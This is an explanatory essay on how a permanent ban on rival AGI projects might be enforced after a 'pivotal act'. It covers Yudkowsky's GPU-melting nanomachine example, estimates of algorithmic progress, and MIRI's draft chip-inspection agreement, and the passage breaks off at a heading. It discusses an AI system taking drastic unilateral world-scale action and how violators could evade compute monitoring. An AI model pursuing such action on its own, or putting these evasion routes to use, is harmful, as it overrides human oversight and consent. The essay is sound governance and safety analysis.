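# Global monitoring to keep a permanent ban on rival AGI development in force

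## What is a pivotal act, and why would its ban on rivals need upkeep?

AI safety writers now commonly use "pivotal act" to mean a decisive action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that stops others from building dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs at about human level across all kinds of cognitive work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The writers who take pivotal acts seriously believe that nobody yet knows how to align such systems, meaning how to make them reliably pursue the goals their builders intend, and that a misaligned one could kill everyone. They also expect the leading project to have only a short head start. If they are right, one careful project does not make the world safe, because a careless one could follow within months. This is the reasoning behind the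 proposal that the first group use its AI, while it is still ahead, to prevent anyone else from building such systems.

In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back, he writes, they would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

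Yudkowsky had sketched the sequence in a September 2021 chat, transcribed as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In his example, DeepMind gets AGI first and somebody else has it a year later. Two years after that, it starts to reach Facebook's AI researchers, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another. The worry does not depend on which organizations are named, because the capability can resume spreading after any single intervention. A lasting ban would therefore seem to need a standing regime of inspection and enforcement after the act that began it.

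### How the meaning of the term changed

Yudkowsky's definition was much wider than a ban on rivals. He wrote the term up in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and the current text of Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies it to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The article marks the phrase as a guarded term, meaning that people should avoid stretching it, because Yudkowsky feared that researchers would defend modest projects through strained connections to the fate of the world. For instance, someone might argue that a paper on unemployment among lorry drivers helps economic growth, which makes countries less hostile to each other and so makes an AI arms race less likely. Yudkowsky does not count such a paper as pivotal, because it is one small contribution among many.

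Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to illustrate what counts as pivotal. Someone deals through a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and the red aces are the good ones. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not matter at all on this scale. The deck might also contain a joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace, which is the closest thing in the article to a permanent ban on AGI. Yudkowsky calls the joker "astronomically significant" but not necessarily good.

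The definition of "pivotal" changed in late 2021. It had covered catastrophes as well as victories, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. Researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for the winning moves alone, and the definition on Arbital now covers only good events that settle a win or drastically raise its probability. Whether a permanent ban qualifies depends on whether a world permanently without AGI is a win, which is a question of values that the inspection designs have no bearing on.

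Popular usage drifted in the meantime. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 forum post, says its author began to hear the phrase only in 2020, and much more often after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. The author suspected that most people had picked it up from context without reading the article, and said some were applying it to "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades". Many writers also use it to mean only the forcible shutdown of every rival AGI project.

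Several of the original examples would not ban anything. One is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. Another is using a limited AI to copy fifty researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment without hurry. At that speed, a century of research takes less than four days. A wiki entry, also titled *Pivotal act*, adds an AI that makes progress on the full alignment problem faster than humans can. These acts would make the world safer without a ban, so they need no inspectors. But the race to AGI may still have to be won, since the fifty researchers could fail or could finish after someone else's AGI is running.

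Arbital's short list of borderline cases also includes a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for "dangerous" technologies. The entry has no explanation, but a plausible reading is that such a government would contain the danger without removing it, and so leave the final outcome open.

### The example of the GPUs

The usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the world's GPUs (graphics processing units). These chips perform many calculations in parallel, and though designed for images, they became the main hardware for AI. The wording of the example is "build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs", which, according to the wiki entry, comes from a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo.

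Yudkowsky does not advocate this. He explains in the MIRI essay that the nanomachines would be needlessly hard to align because they would have to operate in the open world and hunt down every GPU. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies far outside what people will discuss politely, and he can truthfully say that he does not propose this one. The example is a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later. He also thinks that any system too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop the next project.

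The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that AGI laboratories should not plan pivotal acts, and that outsiders with good evidence could handle regulation. In the online debate, one commenter called the destruction of all GPUs "a stalling tactic, not a winning strategy". The commenter reasoned that unless an AI stayed behind to enforce the ban, people would eventually build new GPUs, and by then whoever melted the old ones would probably be in prison or dead. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had never meant that the machines would burn the GPUs once and then switch themselves off.

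In Yudkowsky's own fuller version, the nanomachines melt the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He says this suspends AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas destruction alone would bring only a short and costly delay. The two sides therefore agree that melting the chips once is not enough. The fuller version also includes a monitoring regime, because the machines must find every forbidden cluster on Earth before destroying it, and must keep looking for new ones.

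### What it takes to build an AI system

Whether a ban on GPUs would amount to a ban on AGI depends on the other inputs to AI progress. The three main inputs are computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips, which large projects use by the thousand. Algorithms are the methods that turn computing power into capability, including the model's design, the training procedure and the software that spreads the work over many chips. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images, or records of tasks completed by people or other AI systems. The inputs can partly replace one another. Better algorithms or data let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

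Developers use computing power for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by automatically adjusting its weights, which number from hundreds of billions to trillions in large systems, until its outputs are good by some measure. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model is a large project carried out in a few places, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

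The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to perform 10^24 operations, but a thousand such chips working together with perfect efficiency would need less than twelve days. A limit on total FLOP therefore doesn't determine how many chips a violator needs, because a violator with fewer chips can run them for longer.

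*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is a draft for a halt negotiated between states and led by the United States and China, not a plan for a pivotal act. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper estimates that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. It counts chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

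Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so that inspectors can concentrate on training. If a model that can do catastrophic harm through inference already exists, they write, controls must also cover inference, which would make them more invasive. A ban imposed through a pivotal act starts in that situation, because the first group already has the AI with which it acts. A thief who copied the weights would not need a forbidden training run. Other things being equal, such a ban requires more monitoring than a halt agreed in advance, although the group that imposes it may also have far more capable AI to do the monitoring.

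### The upkeep argument

The case for a standing regime after a pivotal act, in the form of a ban, runs as follows.

1. The act destroys a stock, namely the machines, factories or projects that exist on a particular day.
2. Knowledge, skilled people and motives survive it. So do any factories that the act spared, and the general industry from which people could build others.
3. With these, people can make new machines and start new projects.
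4. One success, by anyone, defeats the ban.
5. Something must therefore keep preventing new projects for as long as the ban is to last.
6. To prevent a hidden project, the enforcer must be able to detect it, and since a project could start anywhere, the detection has to reach everywhere.

The claim that knowledge would survive is the easiest part of the argument to defend. Researchers have published a great deal of how modern AI works, and Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI cites the constant publication of better algorithms as a reason why nobody can simply decide against AGI. Skilled people are scarcer. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the research their draft would restrict, which is few enough to interview but far too many for one act to remove, short of mass murder. Some of their skill would fade, because engineers pass on much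 of the practical knowledge of large training runs without publishing it. After a few decades without such runs, a new project might have to rediscover it. The argument is therefore strongest in the first years of a ban and weaker once a ban has held for two generations.

How intrusive the monitoring has to be depends on how fast people could rebuild, which is an empirical question. Scher and colleagues consider a stricter policy than their own, under which states would decommission existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that then defied the agreement might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure, and inspectors could find chip factories more easily than a few racks of servers. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, under monitoring, to preserve the benefits of present AI. That shortens the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs,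 once it starts, to reach the forbidden capability. Their estimate suggests that if a GPU-melting act also destroyed the factories, fairly light inspection might be enough for perhaps ten years, though the inspectors' work would grow as industry recovered. The estimate is tentative, comes from authors who favour a halt, and assumes that AGI still needs chips on a large scale.

The argument depends most on the premise that one success defeats the ban, which is also the premise most open to dispute. Yudkowsky assumes that a late and poorly equipped AGI project can still kill everyone. That might be false if the first group keeps a much stronger AI that could contain a weaker newcomer or repair the damage. Scher and colleagues respond to a related hope, that society could build defences and adapt, by pointing to biological weapons, where attack may stay cheaper than defence. They add that even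 where defence eventually wins, it will probably lag behind for a time. But their reply concerns a world without a dominant AI on the defenders' side. After a pivotal act, whether the premise holds depends on how large the first group's lead is and how long it lasts. If the lead is large enough, the world can recover from the emergency a breach causes, and the regime can tolerate an occasional miss.

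In the discussion under the 2022 post on the term "pivotal act", a critic questioned thinking in terms of single decisive moves. The critic pointed out that people make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, and only rarely by a heroic rescue. A supporter of the pivotal-act frame replied that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes, and that people could not tell from general rules about complex systems whether it was an exception. The critic's view suggests that a ban could be maintained through several partial barriers, such as export controls, norms among researchers and a few visible chokepoints. If each barrier stopped some projects, none would have to be perfect, and the ban could require less searching than one that relied on detection alone.

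The remaining premise is that enforcing the ban requires detection. An enforcer could prevent rival development without looking for individual culprits, perhaps by controlling the few factories able to make advanced chips and making none. Somebody would still have to check that no other factory had opened. Such blanket measures make a ban less like general surveillance because they leave fewer things to watch, but some monitoring is needed as long as the relevant knowledge and motives survive.

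### Buying time, halting on conditions, and banning for good

How long monitoring must last depends on the purpose of the act, and writers on the subject often treat three different aims as one. The most modest aim is to buy time. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years until the next competitor arrived. Such a delay is valuable only if someone uses it. When a participant in the 2021 chat suggested slowing research by raising public fear, Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for "if we all die at the end".

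A commenter on the 2022 post answered that question with a rule. A delay can be a pivotal act if a second plan comes with it. For example, if another project would secure a good outcome provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the act must let the people who carry it out delay rivals for as long as they need, and the commenter thought that all the pivotal acts Yudkowsky had described were of this second type. With a six-year plan, the ban has to hold for six years, and the destruction alone might achieve that without further upkeep if rebuilding is slow.

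A conditional halt has no date for its end, only conditions. The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues is the clearest example, though again it is a negotiated halt. They expect it to last potentially for decades, and they think that a shorter pause, of five years for example, might reduce the risk substantially and still prove too short. Among the conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions are:

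- a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, and an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI;
- strong controls against misuse and proliferation;
- a single AI development project, under global monitoring, that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as progress on unemployment or on the concentration of power. Yudkowsky's version of the GPU act, with its "unlock", is also a conditional halt, but one group imposes it and presumably decides when the conditions hold. Arbital's entry on preventing hostile superintelligences also says that in the nice case the prevention is only temporary. Most people who have written in favour of pivotal acts want aligned AGI eventually.

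Inspectors have a much harder job under a permanent ban than under a conditional halt, which can tolerate a small yearly risk of failure because it ends. Suppose a regime has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years. Its chance of surviving n years is then 0.99^n, which is about 74% for 30 years, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly failure rate would have to be about 0.1%. The rate may not be constant, since a ban might grow safer as skills fade and institutions settle, or more fragile as algorithms improve and the memory of the danger recedes. But if the rate never falls below some fixed positive number, the chance of survival goes to zero over time, so a permanent ban can last only if its yearly risk keeps falling towards zero fast enough.

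## How fast does a fixed limit on computing power stop being enough?

As algorithms improve, the yearly risk that a ban fails rises, because a limit on computing power that is safe when the ban begins may be too high a few years later. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the computing power needed for a given ability falls.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP to train with today's methods, and that monitoring stops below 10^22. These are the two thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues for a negotiated halt. If the required computing falls by a factor of r each year, it stands at 10^24 / r^t after t years. It reaches 10^22 when r^t equals 100, so

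t = ln(100) / ln(r).

A fixed limit would stop being enough after about 4.2 years if the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2.6 years if it falls by a factor of 6, and 1.1 years if it falls by a factor of 60. The time also depends on how much computing power the capability takes today, which nobody knows. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, the requirement would reach 10^22 FLOP after 12.6, 7.7 and 3.4 years at those same rates. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because of this uncertainty.

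A run of 10^22 FLOP is small enough for one H100 to finish in 116 days, assuming the speed of about 10^15 operations per second that Barnett (2025) gives in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Real runs would take longer, because chips rarely work at full speed and a large model may not fit into one chip's memory. Even so, a patient violator with a permitted cluster could in principle start a run that exceeds the training limit on the day the ban starts, and each year of algorithmic progress shortens the wait.

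The draft allows the regime to lower its thresholds as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. They also cannot safely ignore small clusters, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists both algorithmic progress and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

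### What the published rates measure

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted the next word in standard texts. The computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

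Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending the trend. Over nine years it implies a 22,000-fold saving, and they saw no saving of that size in their data. They also wrote that their work offers no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. The worked example extrapolates in the same way, though over a factor of 100.

A second study led by Ho, in 2025, used scores on a combined set of benchmarks. Its main estimate was 6-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Other methods in the same study gave central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold. The main estimate is sensitive to its data because the study inferred the relationship between computing and ability from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

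The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who is also first author on the draft agreement. For each level of ability on a combined benchmark index, Scher identified the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached it with less training computing than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

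Critics had good reasons to doubt the estimate of 60. The slopes ranged from a factor of about 2 a year at one level of ability to almost 30,000 at another, and a few models can change a slope greatly. A commenter on the full post suspected that two unusually inefficient models were driving the results. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but raised others, including that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Some recent models also use far more computing power to answer questions, which training figures leave out.

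The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on both of Ho's studies, gives a personal best guess of about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The author warns that the evidence is shoddy. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, and the statistical models treat all laboratories as equally good at any given date.

Experiments give lower figures than these historical records. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained older and newer designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and estimated that the computing needed fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined the model recipes and text collections of successive years from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, they found that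 better recipes and data together cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data alone cut it by a factor of 12, and better recipes alone by 3.7. They expected larger models to gain less from careful data selection and more from some of the design improvements.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a still lower estimate for one part of the total in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that improvements to the core learning method have saved less than a factor of 10 in computing power since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data and new kinds of training separately and does not deny that they matter.

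| Saving per year | Estimate | What it covers | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes | Core learning method only, since 2018 | 17.6 |
| 1.57 times | Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pre-training experiments, 2019–2025 | 10.2 |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated pre-training experiments, 2012–2023 | 6.2 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | Records of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
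| 6 times | Ho's 2025 study, as reported by Epoch AI | Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training | 2.6 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 2.0 |
| 16 to 60 times | MIRI | Catch-up to abilities already reached, 2023–2025 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier. Catching up means matching an existing ability with less computing. It is faster partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computing. Distillation reduces the computing needed for existing abilities, but it does not produce higher ones without a more capable teacher.

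If a negotiated halt begins before anyone has built AGI, a violator would have no AGI to use as a teacher, so the catch-up rates probably overstate how quickly the limit would stop being enough. After a pivotal act, outsiders who obtained the first group's AI, or enough of its outputs, could use it as a teacher, and the catch-up rates would be more relevant. The group could slow outsiders' progress by securing the system and restricting access to it.

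### What if the ban also cuts research?

All these rates come from years in which companies and universities put growing effort into AI, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. In the later *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level once governments made it a crime, as investors withdrew and many researchers found safer work. Scher calls the figure speculative and says that it depends on credible enforcement. The figure also applies to a negotiated halt, in which governments support the ban. A group that imposed its ban on unwilling states might face well-funded secret government programmes whose staff would not fear prosecution at home.

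If progress is proportional to effort, the calculation needs only one more term. Let e be the remaining share of effort. The yearly logarithmic gain shrinks from ln(r) to e × ln(r), and the time becomes

t = ln(100) / (e × ln(r)).

If research effort falls to a tenth, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP takes 42 years if the former rate was threefold a year, 26 years if it was sixfold and 11 years if it was sixtyfold. If effort falls to a hundredth, it takes 419, 257 and 112 years. On these numbers, a successful research ban affects how long the threshold lasts far more than any plausible correction to the historical rate.

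The proportional rule may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's essay describes a common model in which each doubling of cumulative research improves efficiency by a factor of 2^k, where k measures the returns to research. Published estimates of k fall both above and below 1. If k is 1, total research must reach a hundred times what has been done so far to produce a hundredfold saving. If all past work equals two years at today's pace, a field working at a tenth of that pace would need almost 2,000 years, or 180 years if k is 2. In this model, progress has been fast because effort kept growing, and even constant effort would bring slower gains each year.

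There are also reasons to expect progress to slow by less than effort falls. Researchers working in parallel often repeat one another's work, so removing nine out of ten might reduce results by much less than nine-tenths. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the 42 years would shrink to about 13. The people who carried on in secret might also be more capable than average, or work for a state that concentrated them on one project.

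Automation is the biggest problem for the guess. Scher's paper notes that AI systems may soon do much of AI research, perhaps all of it. People can copy such systems easily, and small ones may run on consumer hardware, where inspectors would struggle to find them. Prison sentences would not reduce this supply of labour as they reduce the supply of willing human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited in the Dwarkesh Podcast article, observed that automated researchers could make many of the past improvements in training data just by testing one collection of text against another. If anyone outside the group behind a pivotal act had a comparably capable AI, the number of human researchers would be a poor guide to the remaining research effort.

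### Discoveries on small clusters

Limiting chips might slow algorithmic research, since researchers need them for experiments. Barnett tested this idea on 36 innovations in the pre-training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by estimating the computing used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A cap of 8 H100s per researcher would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still take many chips at once.

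The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is one of the advances that needed little computing power. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Scher (2026) treats clusters of fewer than 8 H100s as effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. The draft's limit for unmonitored chips is twice as high, at 16 H100s.

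Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether ideas still worked in large models, so these innovations took more computing than the figures suggest. But researchers under a cap would also use computing more sparingly, and might look for methods suited to small machines. The computing used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would come from a group with around 1,000 H100s, and a tight cap would slow such work more than Barnett's historical figure of one half implies. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically and need to be combined with legal restrictions.

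The work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that Barnett's count, which weights every innovation equally, understates what a cap would prevent. They attribute 88% of the gains in their reconstruction, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing used. The first was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing at a modest level of performance and 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the saving was 352-fold. The second change came in 2022, when researchers corrected the accepted balance between model size and training data. This saved little computing in small runs but reduced the amount needed in large ones by a factor of about 3.7.

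Scale dependence also changes what the yearly rates mean. Byrnes imagines that developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only build larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the 2025 scale, the standard method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, though nobody had improved them. A ban on large training runs would end gains of this kind. The other innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which help about equally at every scale, together added only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 17% a year from 2017 to 2023. At that rate, progress would take roughly 29 years to cover the factor of 100 between the two thresholds, not counting gains from better data and post-training.

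A regime should not rely too heavily on this argument, for two reasons. First, Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated the trends by a factor of at least ten thousand, so a slight error in a slope would change the result considerably. Second, their argument is mainly about discovering new methods and much less about using known ones. The transformer already beat the LSTM in small runs, so a researcher with few chips could have recognised it as an improvement. A violator who then trained with it at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP would be working at about the scale where they estimate the large savings. Chip limits would hide improvements that become visible only in big runs, like the 2022 correction, but people would still know the methods already discovered.

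### Sudden jumps and a cheaper route to AGI

Progress is less steady than a constant yearly rate suggests. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the required computing 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. In the worked example, a jump of that size would lower the requirement from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the requirement otherwise fell 3-fold a year, the regime would lose 1.8 of its 4.2 years. If a research ban had stretched the 4.2 years to 42, the same discovery would take away 18 years. At the top of the interval, a single invention would lower the requirement to about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the monitoring threshold.

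Research bans make jumps in algorithmic efficiency less likely, since fewer people look for them, but also harder to predict. After twenty years without a jump, monitors could not tell whether the next one was far off or had already been made in secret. They would need to set computing thresholds low enough to leave a margin for at least one discovery on the scale of the transformer, which means watching much smaller clusters than seems necessary given the current state of algorithms.

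Byrnes expects AGI to come from a new design that works more like the human brain than today's language models do. He thinks such a system would not depend on training data for its abilities, and that an efficient version would need very little computing power to go from untrained to AGI. If he is right, the requirement may already be far below 10^22 FLOP. In that case, the limit would have failed before the ban began, without anyone noticing, and the formula would give no useful answer.

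Byrnes describes two views of how quickly a new kind of AI becomes efficient. One holds that once people try to do something with machine learning, they soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a long series of improvements that take many thousands of person-years of work and together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude. Byrnes holds the first view and takes the modest gains since the transformer as support for it, though he admits that the analogy is weak evidence and that he has no experience training language models.

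How much warning inspectors get depends on which school is right. If the second school is right, the first brain-like AGI would be clumsy and expensive, and inspectors might notice it and have years to respond while its cost fell. If the first school is right, a cheap version could follow almost immediately.

Nobody has demonstrated a system that could grow into AGI on a handful of ordinary machines. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on modest resources, but that doesn't mean people will find its method soon. Scher and colleagues say that their proposal would be technically sufficient if implemented today, but that new development methods could undermine it. The longer a ban lasts, the more chances there are for someone to find a method that needs less computing power. Tracking AI chips would do little to stop a system that runs on ordinary machines, so the regime would have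 to stop the research itself or extend its monitoring to ordinary computers.

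## How would the world's AI chips be inspected?

AI chips are much easier to monitor than training methods, because they have to be made, sold, shipped and plugged in, while a method can cross a border in a conversation. Few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them. TSMC probably makes most of these processors in two or three plants, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. The chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible in public satellite images.

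MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed plan for inspecting chips. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, move every cluster above a size limit into monitored sites, check what the chips there are doing, and act against violators. The plan is for a negotiated halt, in which governments share their records and admit inspectors. A group that imposed a ban through a pivotal act would need the same information but could not count on governments to cooperate.

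### The training bands and the 16-chip limit

The draft agreement would leave training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, require approval and monitoring from there up to 10^24, and ban training above that. For a run that needs approval, the developer would give the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. During the run, the inspectorate could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the training if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt some uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

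A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so they aim only to prevent large modifications.

Inspectors cannot count the operations of a computer they don't know about, so the FLOP limits only work alongside a limit on unregistered hardware. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents serves this purpose. At about 10^15 operations per second each, 16 H100s together perform 1.6 × 10^16, and the time they need to reach the banned band is

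10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming that the chips use a number format that doubles the H100's speed and are busy half the time. The limit therefore does little to keep people out of the monitored band, but it makes reaching the banned one slow and impractical.

Hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. One H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit equals roughly 50 to 160 PCs. Some universities and small companies would still have to register their machines and hand them over to a monitored site.

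Smaller clusters take longer to reach 10^24 FLOP and are harder to find. The table gives the draft's figures and its target dates for registering clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering | Difficulty of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
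| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | No attempt |

The clusters that could break the ban in an afternoon are the easiest to find, and those that inspectors might miss would need months or years to break it. This is a strong argument for policing AI through its chips, but it weakens as algorithms improve and the times in the table get shorter. The times also assume that each cluster works alone. Several small or scattered clusters, which may escape detection, could in principle do the work of a large one. The draft therefore treats chips linked for joint work as one cluster and limits their combined memory as well as their speed.

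### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors would start without a reliable count of the world's AI chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions existed and that they knew of no central tracking, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. Manufacturers have shipped many more since. The owners include cloud companies, AI start-ups, universities, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and without a central register outsiders cannot say exactly how many chips each holds.

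AI chips are concentrated in large clusters. Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to data on AI supercomputers, with a few very large clusters and many small ones. They therefore expect governments to register most of the world's AI chips quickly, though registering most of the clusters would take much longer.

The best available estimate of chips that are unaccounted for is of those smuggled into China, which the United States has tried to cut off from advanced chips through export controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Even the lower figure is more than 6,000 times the 16-chip limit. But the estimate counts chips that left the legal trade and doesn't measure how many chips someone could keep out of a register. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers, where the Chinese authorities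 could find them if they wanted to.

Owners of clusters above the limit would have to report them. Governments would check the reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centers, pay owners to hand over their chips, and investigate the repair and resale trades. Inspectors would visit any site with unusually high power use. Each government would give the inspectorate an updated register every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, since someone might repair it.

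The registration targets roughly follow the arithmetic in the table. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and has to register by day 10, while a cluster of 100 needs 117 days and has to register by day 100. But larger clusters within the same size group could reach 10^24 FLOP before their deadline, so the schedule also depends on early reporting and on what intelligence agencies learned before the agreement began. The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above 16 chips, but an appendix inconsistently allows two years for those with between 16 and 100, which is probably more realistic.

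National police have the best tools for this search, but states also need to check that other states are not hiding chips. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful for checking other states at every cluster size. They rate satellites as very useful for sites of 10,000 chips or more but only somewhat useful at 1,000, and they do not rely on power monitoring below 10,000. After a pivotal act, a group without other governments' cooperation could lose access to the sales records and the police. To find clusters smaller than about 1,000 chips, it would then depend mostly on spies and informers, or on any new detection methods its AI had provided.

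### Why MIRI would track chips and not data centers

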